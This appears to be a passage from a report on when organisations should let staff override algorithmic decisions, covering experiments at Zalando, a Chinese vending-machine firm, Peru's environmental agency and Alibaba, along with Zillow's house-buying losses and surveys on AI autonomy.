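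The evidence on uncertain demand is mixed. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, ran a field experiment with about 1,888 retail products and found that people improved a machine-learning forecast most when it was long-range and uncertainty was low. They improved it least when it was short-range and uncertainty was high, which seems to contradict Choi and colleagues. But Revilla and colleagues looked at forecast accuracy and Choi and colleagues at stocking decisions, and Kesavan and colleagues found that a more accurate forecast need not bring more profit. The evidence that people help with new products is stronger, because it comes from both Choi and colleagues and the car-parts experiment.

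### People with AI against the better of the two

Two large reviews show how often a person and an AI system together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these experiments tested something close to an override right.

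The reviewers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, to compare tasks as different as diagnosis and writing. Combinations of people and software beat people alone by 0.64, enough to lift an average performer to about the 74th percentile, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. A company that only compares its staff with and without the software will see an improvement, and may miss that the software would have done better alone.

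Combining people with AI produced better decisions than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse decisions than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments found both effects using the same design and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each task. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Participants judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

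The kind of task also mattered. When people chose between fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better than either (*g* = 0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

Few of these experiments involved generative AI, so the same researchers built a review that AI agents update as new studies appear. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. The pattern is much the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies did not measure the AI alone,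 and it falls to 0.20 without the outliers.

In the newer review, results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task than where they worked on the same part. This time, explanations were linked to larger gains over people working alone. Both findings are correlations across studies that also differed in other ways, and the reviewers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. AI agents also chose the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers. The main results closely match those of the earlier review, which people compiled by hand, so a serious error in them is less likely.

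Neither review shows that organisations should remove people from decisions. The benchmark is demanding because experimenters learn whether the person or the AI was better only after the experiment, and a company may not know in advance. Averages also give no extra weight to rare but serious errors. In many laboratory tasks, participants see only what the AI sees. Someone reading a hotel review on a screen has no equivalent of the merchant's knowledge of car models, so these experiments measure bias and noise better than they measure private information.

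### What good overriders have

To improve on a system's decision, a person needs information that the system lacks, and some jobs provide more of it than others. At the car-parts retailer that Choi and colleagues studied, analysts with a dedicated role in stocking decisions did worse than generalists, according to *Predictive Analytics* (2023), a summary by AICPA & CIMA, the accounting bodies behind the research. It also reports that the value of human intervention depended on whether analysts could obtain varied information that the model could not capture. A specialist who spends all day with the model's figures may learn little beyond them.

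People who override an algorithm often can't see what would have happened if they hadn't, so they miss feedback that should help them tell useful information from noise. A judge who detains a defendant never sees whether the person would have come back to court, and a merchant who takes a part off the shelf doesn't see the sales it would have made. Chen and colleagues describe a theoretical study by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2022), in which a person who can always override an algorithm, and never deliberately tests it, may never find out whether they or the algorithm is more accurate. This may be why the judges did not get better with experience.

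An organisation can supply the missing feedback by following the software in a small random share of the cases that people wanted to change, as the car-parts chain did, and then showing each person how those cases turned out compared with the ones they did change. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the characteristics of released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, though they did not test whether this works. Showing people only the algorithm's mistakes could backfire. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that, in laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations at a retailer, managers reacted more strongly to errors from AI than to errors from traditional forecasting systems, and made larger adjustments when the AI performed poorly.

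Even well-informed people override badly when their incentives are wrong. *(When) Does Human Intervention in Predictive Analytics Judgments Help Or Hurt?*, an academic summary of the research at the car-parts retailer, reports that analysts whom the company held accountable for specific outcomes tended to go along with their evaluators' views at the expense of good judgement. Whether accountability for results improves overrides therefore depends on who judges the results and what that person wants.

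Judges face similar pressure from the public. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges seeking re-election in competitive partisan races became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so scrutiny reduced the number of overrides without making the decisions more accurate.

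A recommendation can also change the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright's results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of certain choices for judges, for example if a judge expects less blame for a release that the algorithm had endorsed. By the same logic, a judge who overrides a recommendation to detain risks more blame, so some judges may follow it even when they have good private information against it. An organisation that wants people to use such information has to protect them when reasonable overrides turn out badly.

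## Limiting which overrides take effect

An organisation that expects some overrides to help and others to do harm can allow overrides but limit them. Under a cap, people choose which decisions to override, up to a set number. Under a filter, people propose as many overrides as they like, and a central rule determines which take effect. Zalando tested a filter on its discounts, and a Chinese vending-machine company tested a cap on changes to its restocking plans.

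### How Zalando's filter ranks overrides

A category manager's override at Zalando is always a single discount for a product across all countries. This saves time, because an average category contains about 39,000 products, but it ignores differences in demand between countries, which the software can reflect by setting separate discounts. The pricing managers' batch approval does not correct this. Nobody could review each price by hand, because the task covers about 900,000 articles in 25 countries (Gouttes, 2024, *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*).

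The filter Huelden and colleagues tested compares the profit margins that Zalando's models predict at the manager's price and at the software's price, then ranks all the overrides by the difference. Zalando already used this measure to judge how efficient its prices were, but had not applied it to people's decisions.

Suppose a pair of boots has a full price of €100 and costs the company €50. The software recommends 20 per cent off, and a manager changes this to 40 per cent. The software predicts sales of 100 pairs at its own discount and 160 pairs at the manager's, so the predicted profit is 100 × €30 = €3,000 without the override and 160 × €10 = €1,600 with it. The override has a predicted difference of −€1,400, which puts it near the bottom of the ranking. The manager may know something that the forecast leaves out, but that knowledge would have to be worth more than €1,400 for the override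 to increase profit.

An override can do well on this measure because the software looks for the most profitable price under constraints. It must meet revenue targets, and safety rules limit how deep a discount can be and how much it can change from one week to the next. Suppose these rules stop the software at 20 per cent off a pair of sandals, where it expects to sell 20 pairs for a profit of €600. At 40 per cent off, it expects to sell 90 pairs for a profit of €900. The manager is free to choose the larger discount, and the forecast supports that choice.

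Huelden and colleagues believe this explains why some overrides were very profitable, though they did not test it separately. If they are right, the managers added value partly by judging that a safety rule was too cautious for a particular product. A company could get some of that benefit by loosening the rule.

### Blocking the worst overrides, then all of them

The first experiment covered only the half of the overrides that the filter ranked lowest, because Zalando did not want to risk blocking good ones. It involved about 32,000 products in 12 countries. In a randomly chosen group, Zalando blocked the overrides and kept the software's prices, while in the other group the overrides took effect as usual. Blocking raised prices by about 30 per cent and cut revenue by 60 per cent, but raised profit by 237 per cent.

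The profit figure is so large partly because these products made very little profit with the managers' discounts. Profit cannot exceed revenue, so if profit more than tripled while revenue fell by 60 per cent, it must have started at no more than about 12 per cent of revenue. In part of the sample, the discounted products were losing money. The filter also distinguished bad overrides from worse ones, as blocking the lower-ranked half of this group gained more than twice as much profit as blocking the other half.

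Prices also varied more between countries once the company blocked the overrides, which supports the view that uniform discounts were part of the problem. However, blocking cut the number of items sold by 65 per cent, and a fashion retailer has to clear its unsold stock eventually. A 15-day experiment cannot show what the company later earned on those items.

The second experiment covered the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries, and lasted 13 days. This time Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group. Managers had obtained approval for overrides on about 7 per cent of product-country combinations. For those combinations, blocking cut revenue by 38 per cent. Profit was 13 per cent lower, but that difference could be due to chance. Across the whole range, revenue and profit were each about 4 per cent lower, and these differences could also be due to chance.

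Huelden and colleagues then split the approved overrides at the middle of the filter's ranking.

| Overrides blocked | Change in price | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower-ranked half | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +14% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: lower-ranked half | +14% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
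| Second experiment: higher-ranked half | +14% | −51% | −32% |

Blocking the higher-ranked half clearly lost money, so many of the managers' discounts were better than the software's. The estimated loss was about four times the profit gained by blocking the lower-ranked half. A company that had to either accept or forbid all overrides would therefore probably do better to accept them, and a filter could do a little better still.

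The evidence for blocking the filter's lower half comes mainly from the first experiment. Huelden and colleagues attribute the weaker result in the second to its smaller number of observations, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect was also much smaller. Blocking moved prices by 14 per cent in the second experiment, compared with 30 per cent in the first, so the managers' discounts were probably closer to the software's. The second experiment also included only overrides that pricing managers had approved. The gain from a filter thus seems to depend on how far managers depart from the software at the time.

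As a rough estimate from these figures, blocking only the lower-ranked half of the overrides in the second experiment would have raised Zalando's profit on the products with overrides by about 5 per cent, compared with accepting them all. Those products bring in about 7 per cent of the company's profit, so total profit would rise by about 0.3 per cent. The gain would have been much larger in the conditions of the first experiment.

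### Two changes per machine

A cap on the number of overrides still lets workers choose which ones to make. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested one at a major Chinese retailer that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines and sells about 4,000 products. An AI system decides how much of each product to put into each machine. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to three groups. The first could not override the system, the second could override it freely, and the third could make at most two downward overrides per machine (changes that put in less of a product than the system had chosen).

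Compared with no overrides, free overrides reduced stock by 1.95 per cent but also cut sales by 1.19 per cent. With the cap, stock fell by 1.28 per cent, about two-thirds as much, and sales did not fall.

The remaining third of the stock reduction was probably not worth the lost sales. Suppose a machine holds goods worth $1,000 and sells $2,000 a month at a gross margin of 30 per cent. Losing 1.19 per cent of sales costs about $7 of margin a month. Free overrides reduce stock by about $7 more. Even if holding stock costs 5 per cent of its value each month, through expiry and tied-up money, that saves only about 35 cents a month.

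Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to workers with a cap choosing better products to override. The overall figures support this explanation, because if capped workers had only made fewer changes of the same quality, a 1.28 per cent cut in stock would have come with a fall in sales of about 0.8 per cent. The researchers also estimated the effect on just those products that workers changed because the rule let them. This matters because a small average effect across all products can come from a large effect on a few. For example, if workers changed 10 per cent of the quantities and total sales fell by 1.19 per cent, sales of the changed products would have fallen by about 12 per cent.

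The gains from the cap were largest for experienced workers, for products that workers had a strong incentive to sell, and for products whose sales were still growing. The result for growing products matches the car-parts experiment. Workers' incentives may also explain why the cap applied to downward changes. Some reductions may have saved workers effort, because they had less to carry, without improving the stock. Japanese vending-machine workers similarly resisted advice that meant more work.

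The researchers also simulated a personalised policy, which tailors the override rule to each case. In the simulation, it raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1 per cent. No worker has used this policy. Such a simulation can overstate the benefit if it uses the same records both to choose the best rules and to measure how well those rules work, so the company would need another experiment to confirm the figure.

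### Why scarcity improves the choice

A worker who can override freely can act on every doubt, but one limited to two overrides has to act only on the strongest ones. This raises the average quality of overrides as long as the worker has some idea which ones matter most. If the worker cannot tell, the cap reduces the gains and losses from overriding in the same proportion.

When a limit covers a longer period, the person must also decide whether to use an override now or save it. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who allocates places in housing for homeless people. By default, a place goes to the household in greatest need. The caseworker can override this when another household would benefit more, but only *k* times over the remaining decisions. Let *V*(*t*, *k*) be the expected total benefit with *t* decisions and *k* overrides left. The best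 rule is to override when the gain from doing so is at least

*V*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1)

The threshold for using an override is the value of having one more available later. Suppose that overriding brings no gain in half of the cases, a gain of 2 in a quarter and a gain of 10 in the remaining quarter, for an average of 3. With two decisions and one override left, the caseworker should save the override if the first case offers a gain of 2, because the last case is worth 3 on average. With three decisions and one override left, the threshold rises to 4.75. At the last decision it falls to zero, so the caseworker should use the override for any gain.

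In the example, limiting the caseworker to one override also lowers the expected gain over two decisions from 6 to 4.75. The average gain per override rises from 6 to 7.6, but the caseworker must sometimes give up a useful override. People in this model never make harmful overrides, so a limit can only reduce the total gain. A cap improves results only when some of the overrides it prevents would have made matters worse. That was apparently the case at the vending-machine company, where unrestricted overrides reduced sales.

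How patient the caseworker should be depends on the shape of the distribution of gains. Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying all the gains by the same number does not change how often the best rule uses an override. In one family of distributions, a caseworker with one override for two decisions should use it on the first about 32 per cent of the time when gains are fairly even, but only 20 per cent of the time when a few cases offer very large gains.

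A cap of two overrides per machine is easy to understand, and workers have no reason to save overrides because they cannot use them on another machine. When a few cases matter far more than the rest, a shared allowance, such as 40 overrides a week across 20 machines, lets workers use more of them on those cases. But an allowance that expires encourages trivial overrides at the end of the week, much as the medical-device company's monthly target produced a late burst of pointless queries.

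There is less evidence that people ration overrides as the model recommends. Pokharel and colleagues examined homelessness services in St Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers had no algorithm and no numerical limit on overrides. The researchers estimated the caseworkers' usual pattern of placements statistically and counted departures from it as overrides. When more places in longer-term housing had recently become free, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a basic shelter if the usual pattern pointed to housing. The odds of this kind of override were 19 per cent lower for an increase of about four free places in a week. This fits the model, but as the researchers acknowledge, it also fits the simpler explanation that people use more discretion when resources are less scarce.

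### Limits on size and direction

An organisation can also restrict the kind of change that people may make, for example by banning small changes, which take time and rarely improve a forecast much. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) tested such a ban with people who adjusted statistical forecasts of demand for products, some of which were on promotion. The ban reduced unnecessary changes, but it also deterred useful ones and encouraged excessively large ones, and the forecasts were less accurate. Someone who wants to raise a forecast by 3 per cent may raise it by 10 if that is the minimum.

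Another group received advice to adjust forecasts only in promotion periods. Users often ignored the advice, and accuracy did not improve. They also found the advice less acceptable than the ban.

The opposite restriction, a maximum size for each change, did better in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. The tasks differed, but a maximum has the advantage that people cannot evade it by making a larger change.

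The direction of an override may also help decide whether to accept it. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in *Forecast value added in demand planning*. People's adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially large ones. A company could use a crude filter that accepts large reductions and sends increases for review.

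Copying such a rule from elsewhere is risky. In the vending-machine experiment, downward changes were the ones that reduced sales when workers could make them freely. Lowering an over-optimistic forecast makes it more accurate, but putting fewer drinks into a machine can leave it empty. Whether it is safe to allow overrides in one direction depends on the decision and on the errors that the particular algorithm makes.

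An organisation can correct a change instead of accepting or rejecting it. Fildes and colleagues found that adjusted forecasts improved when a procedure removed their usual bias. For example, if a planner's increases have been twice as large as they should have been, the organisation could halve the next one. This keeps some of the planner's information, though a planner who notices may start to double every increase.

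Requiring a written reason for each change is a milder limit than a cap, because people can still make as many changes as they can justify. *Forecasting: theory and practice*, a large review of forecasting research, cites evidence that this requirement reduces needless changes (*Forecasting* (2020)). The reasons also give the company a record of what people thought the algorithm had missed.

### When the filter's own model is wrong

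A filter fails differently from a cap when the algorithm is wrong. Zalando's filter evaluates the manager's price using the company's own predictions, so a forecast error can also distort the ranking. If the boots in the earlier example are going out of fashion, the forecast might still predict 100 sales at 20 per cent off, while the manager can see that the true figure will be 20, against 110 at 40 per cent off. The real profit is €600 at the software's discount and €1,100 at the manager's, so the override would gain €500. The filter blocks it because the forecast implies a loss of €1,400. The overrides most at risk are those that correct the forecast's largest errors, and these errors are what make the manager's private information valuable.

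Such corrections occur in practice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff at a child-maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. A filter that compared each decision with the same faulty score would have tended to block these overrides. Unlike such a filter, a supervisor can consider the reason for an override.

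A cap still lets the worker make the most important corrections, but only a few. Suppose a university closes for the holidays and the software keeps filling the vending machines on campus. If the cap is two products per visit, the worker can reduce those two, and the rest will expire. Say unlimited overrides lose $2 on an ordinary visit and save $60 on a visit to a closed campus, while capped overrides gain $1 and $4. Unlimited overrides are then better overall if more than about one visit in 20 is to a closed campus. A company could avoid the choice by letting workers report a closed site and suspend restocking there without counting this against the cap.

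A filter can learn from planners' past decisions instead of relying on the algorithm's own predictions. In *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025) used four years of purchasing records from a maker of materials-handling equipment to predict when a planner would improve an order that the software recommended. Only those orders go to the planner, and the rest go through automatically. The filter can therefore recognise types of order on which planners tend to know more than the software, even without identifying the reason.

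The filter automated about 84 per cent of the recommendations. Automating the same share at random would have kept about 16 per cent of the planners' improvements, and the filter kept three times as many, or roughly half. Whether losing the other half is acceptable depends on how much those improvements were worth compared with the time the planners saved and the bad changes the company avoided.

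Such a filter also cuts off its own supply of information. Once an order goes through automatically, nobody learns what the planner would have done, and the filter has fewer examples to learn from as products and suppliers change. Imdahl and colleagues therefore included the value of learning when they set the cut-off. In simplified form, let *q* be the predicted chance that the planner will improve the order, *G* the gain if so, *R* the cost of asking and *L* the value of what the filter learns from the answer. The order should go to the planner if

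*q* > (*R* − *L*)/*G*

If improving an order gains $40 and showing it to the planner costs $6, the planner should see only orders with more than a 15 per cent chance of improvement. If each of the planner's answers is also worth $2 as data for the filter, the cut-off falls to 10 per cent. In the study's data, the filter stayed accurate over time despite the missing observations.

Zalando's filter would have a similar problem in regular use. The experiments could measure its mistakes because the company chose at random which overrides to block. If it blocked the entire lower half every week, it would never see how those discounts would have performed, so it could not tell whether the filter had stopped working. Letting through a random 5 per cent of the overrides it would otherwise block would provide a comparison. If the filter is right, this gives up only about 5 per cent of its gain.

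People may also change their behaviour once they know about a filter. The category managers were unaware of the first Zalando experiment, so its result does not show how they would respond. They might stop proposing overrides that they expect to fail, including good ones, or change the size of a discount to get it through, as users did under the minimum in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*. A cap is more predictable, because workers know in advance that their two changes will take effect. A company could also combine the two by filtering overrides but letting each manager force through a few blocked ones a week, so that a manager who is sure about the boots can still discount them when the forecast disagrees.

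## Leaving the decision to the algorithm

An organisation can also let the software decide without asking its staff. This makes decisions faster, because no case waits for a person, and usually more consistent, because the software applies the same rule to every case. But the organisation loses its staff's private information, and with it a check on bad data. Staff at the child-maltreatment hotline, for example, were less likely to follow risk scores that were wrong. Without that check, a fault continues until someone notices the results. If a fault makes an insurer's software wrongly decide 100 of its 1,000 claims a day, the insurer makes 200 wrong decisions when handlers notice within two days, and 2,000 when nobody notices for twenty.

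### Assigning cases in Peru

Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, penalises companies that break environmental rules. Its legal analysts have nine months from the notice of charges to finish a case, or up to twelve with an extension, after which the case expires. Team managers traditionally assigned the cases, and some analysts ended up with many more than others. In 2023 the agency hired dozens of temporary analysts to clear a backlog and tried letting an algorithm assign the cases.

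Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested an algorithm for assigning cases on 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. The algorithm used each case's complexity, its legal deadline and the expected time for each stage of the work to look for the allocation that would complete the most cases within the analysts' capacity. It first drew up lists for everyone. The agency kept the lists for 56 randomly chosen analysts, erased those for the other 39 and asked managers to distribute the cases from the erased lists among those 39, so the two groups had similar cases.

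The agency wanted its analysts to finish every case by the end of 2023. They finished 44 per cent of the cases assigned by managers and 38 per cent of those assigned by the algorithm in time, or 40 per cent overall. After adjusting for differences between sectors, cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimated that the algorithm reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points, or about 42 of its 833 cases. The result is not certain, because when they reshuffled the analysts between the groups 1,000 times, a gap at least this large appeared by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

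This is probably because managers gave the complex cases to experienced analysts. When managers assigned the work, analysts with above-average legal experience were about 15 points more likely than others to receive a complex case, compared with 3 points under the algorithm. The algorithm reduced timely completion by less than 1 point for simple cases and by about 9.5 points for complex ones. This difference is only weakly significant, and it did not appear in another of the researchers' tests.

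Some of what the managers knew, such as how experienced their analysts were, was also in the agency's records, but the algorithm ignored those records. It could not have used records for 34 of the planned analysts, because the agency ran it in June, before hiring them. An algorithm that ran later and used these records might have closed part of the gap. Managers also learned from daily contact how well each analyst wrote and how reliable they were under pressure, which the records did not show. But the managers may have done better in the experiment than they normally would, because they had fewer analysts to think about than usual.

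The algorithm spread the work more evenly, but this did not help the agency finish more cases. It worked no better in teams where managers had distributed cases unequally, and those teams finished more of their cases on time. A manager who gives a fast analyst 20 cases and a slow one 10 may seem unfair but get more done.

The researchers found no effect on fines, how often companies appealed, or whether the appeals succeeded. These outcomes exist only for cases that reached a decision, and the method of assignment affected which cases did. The results are therefore evidence against a large fall in quality, but they do not rule out a small one.

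The agency also tested using the software only for advice. It showed analysts a suggested completion date for a random selection of their cases, which they could ignore. This raised timely completion by about 4 points. Among cases on the same analyst's list, the gain was 5.3 points where managers had assigned the cases and 0.5 points where the algorithm had, although the difference between these gains could be due to chance. The gain may only reflect analysts doing the dated cases first. But where managers had assigned the cases, analysts with more dated cases also finished a larger share of their whole list, which suggests a real gain, unless managers had given the dated cases to their better analysts.

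### Customer service at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an experiment that the Chinese online retailer Alibaba ran with 647 customer service workers for 17 days in August 2024. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent that handled routine enquiries, and answered all other customers themselves. These workers were on the loop, because they could step in but the agent's replies did not need their approval. The other workers handled every chat without the agent. About 6 per cent of the 680,676 chats in the study, which also covered the two weeks before the agent started, were routine enough for the agent.

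Those routine chats became about 15 per cent shorter. Customers were not significantly more likely to contact the company again about the same problem within a week, but their ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. To find out why, Wang and colleagues matched each of the 11,069 chats the agent had started with a similar chat a worker had handled alone.

| What happened in the chat | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
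|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished it alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software passed on a problem the agent could not solve | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software passed on a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

Workers could rescue chats that had failed for technical reasons, though it took longer than if they had handled the chat from the start. They did much worse with customers who were already frustrated. In those chats they sent about nine messages on average, compared with ten in the other handovers, and were less active in asking questions and offering solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers made less effort because they thought the chat was already lost. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative usually did so earlier,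 and the damage was smaller.

Late intervention may not explain all of this difference. The software selected these chats because the customer was frustrated, but the researchers could not select the matching chats that way. Some customers would have become frustrated with a human worker too, and their low ratings count against the AI agent.

Earlier handovers would also leave most of the problem unsolved, because the chats that the agent finished alone account for roughly two-thirds of the fall in ratings, weighted by their share of all chats. Customers in these chats were no more likely to contact the company again, so the agent apparently solved their problems as often as people did. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how it communicated. A system that calls in a person only when something goes wrong would miss this, as would a company that measured only repeat contacts.

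Workers with the AI agent switched away to other customers less often during the chats they still handled themselves, and ratings for these chats rose by 0.09. Because these chats made up 94 per cent of the total, the small gain offset the large loss on routine ones, and the overall rating did not change significantly. If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would start to fall once the agent handled more than about 18 per cent of chats. But taking more routine work away from people might increase the benefit to their other customers, and newer AI models may communicate better than the 2024 system.

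### Zillow's house prices

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell. An algorithm forecast what each house would be worth in a few months, and Zillow made the owner a cash offer. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the house-buying business and cut a quarter of its staff. Estate agents and rival buyers blamed a faulty algorithm, according to The Real Deal's *Humans vs machines* (2021). Other reporting suggests that Zillow's managers had also stopped staff from correcting prices.

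At Zillow, more than 100 analysts checked the algorithm's prices against comparable sales, according to *What Went Wrong With Zillow* (Parker and Putzier, 2021), a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper's owner also owns a competitor of Zillow. In spring 2021, Zillow was making more profit per house than planned but buying too few houses. Current and former employees said that Zillow then changed its system to add up to 7 per cent to the analysts' suggested prices so that more owners would accept. Analysts could still propose a lower price, but the automatic addition could cancel the reduction. Some employees complained that the company was paying too much, but this had little effect.

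Accounts differ on how much influence staff had over prices. The Real Deal reported that Zillow had removed most human involvement and relied mainly on its automated estimate, although an anonymous source told it that pricing specialists helped to resolve discrepancies in house values. Investors who sued the company allege that managers were raising the algorithm's prices while Zillow told the public that better software explained its growth. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarises these allegations without deciding whether they are true. If the employees' account is right, Zillow's managers set a general rule that overrode the people who checked individual houses, so the company did not leave its prices entirely to an algorithm.

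The effect of that rule on the loss is unclear, because other things went wrong at the same time. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million in the third quarter and expected to lose at least $240 million more in the fourth. Its chief executive blamed forecasts that had failed to predict both rises and falls in prices during the pandemic. Zillow also bought 9,680 houses that quarter but sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021) reports that contractors were scarce and that some gave Zillow's repairs low priority because it paid less than its rivals. An employee estimated that holding a house cost $225 a day. At that rate, holding a house for two extra months would cost $13,500, while adding 7 per cent to the price of a $350,000 house would cost $24,500.

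A company can lose money buying houses even if its pricing algorithm is right on average. GeekWire's *How homeowners defeated Zillow’s AI, ultimately leading to Zillow Offers’ demise* points out that owners tend to reject offers that are too low and accept those that are too high. Suppose that half of the offers are 5 per cent too high and half are 5 per cent too low. If only the owners with high offers accept, the company overpays by 5 per cent on every house it buys. Analysts who know the local market could reduce this loss by lowering the high offers, but the company would then buy fewer houses, and Zillow wanted to buy more.

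Zillow's competitors don't provide a clean comparison. Redfin had specialists review every offer and Opendoor employed property professionals in its pricing teams, but Opendoor reported a net loss in the same quarter. Zillow could have measured the effect of the addition by leaving it off a random group of houses, but it did not.

### How often AI acts without approval

The consultancy Avanade, which sells AI services, published a survey in late 2026 of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The research firm Vanson Bourne interviewed them in August and September. For each of five types of AI, between 54 and 59 per cent said the systems their teams use can act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval (Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The share was lowest for generative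 tools and highest for chatbots and virtual agents.

The headline figure combines two different arrangements. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* reports that only 19 per cent of respondents said generative AI completes whole processes without routine approval, while 29 per cent said it needs explicit approval before it acts. Many of the rest presumably use AI that acts within rules people have set. The managers were describing their own teams, so the figures reflect what they believe their systems can do, not what share of decisions the systems make alone.

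Companies report much less autonomy when surveys ask about important decisions. In a survey of 505 executives at large companies, HFS Research (2026) found that only 7 per cent operate AI with high autonomy in critical workflows. Companies may be leaving many small decisions to AI while keeping people involved in the important ones.

Responsibility is often unclear. In Avanade's survey, 37 per cent of respondents said that AI had created confusion about who owns a decision. Deloitte surveyed 3,500 business leaders and found that at 23 per cent of organisations it was unclear who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, according to IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026). These organisations may also have no one with the authority to take a decision back from the software.

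### When full automation works better

Software has done better alone when people had little useful information to add or had a reason to decide badly. The bail algorithm outperformed most judges, who usually decided from a short written report. At the vending-machine company, forbidding overrides led to higher sales than allowing unlimited overrides. Ferreira and Cermeño León also cite research in which limiting officials' discretion helped by reducing favouritism or the loss of public money, for example in choosing who receives cash benefits.

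Full automation can also be better when people have something to add, if their time is worth more elsewhere. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who can either improve the AI's work on one project or start another. Each project takes a fixed time *t*₀, plus whatever extra effort *t* the worker chooses. It succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−*q* − *t*)

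where *q* measures how capable the AI is. The worker completes the most successful projects by adding no effort at all once *q* reaches ln(1 + *t*₀), which means that the AI alone succeeds in at least *t*₀/(1 + *t*₀) of projects. Time is measured in units that each cut the chance of failure by about 63 per cent. If one unit is 15 minutes and the fixed time is an hour, *t*₀ is 4, and the worker should leave the AI alone once it succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

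The threshold applies only if a failed project does no harm beyond the time wasted on it. A wrongly rejected insurance claim or a leak of customer data does far more harm, so the AI would need to be much more reliable. The worker also needs an accurate estimate of the AI's success rate. If the AI succeeds 60 per cent of the time but the worker believes the figure is 80 per cent, the worker adds no effort and completes about 12 per cent fewer successful projects than with the right amount of effort.

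### Returning a decision to staff

A company can leave decisions to software and pass to people only the cases in which the software is unreliable. Orchard, an American property company, used an automated system for about 70 per cent of its valuations. People valued the rest, including houses with too few comparable properties nearby. This approach requires software that can detect when its estimate is uncertain. At Alibaba, the software detected many technical problems in time but often identified frustrated customers too late, so workers also needed permission to step in without waiting for an alert.

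When an algorithm makes the whole decision, a company can agree in advance which results will return that decision to staff. Zillow could have used its margin on houses, which it aimed to keep within 2 per cent of zero, according to a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire. The average profit reached almost 6 per cent in the second quarter of 2021, so the forecasts were already off by far more than the company intended, although the error was still making money. If a result outside the range in either direction had triggered a review, Zillow could have stopped to check its forecasts before buying most of the 9,680 houses.

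Some decisions have no such obvious measure of success. The company can leave a random share of cases with staff and compare the results. It would need about 1,500 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in timely completion from 40 to 35 per cent. The Peruvian experiment had only 1,405 cases in total, which helps explain why its result was uncertain. A small company might have to collect cases for a year or more, or look only for larger differences.

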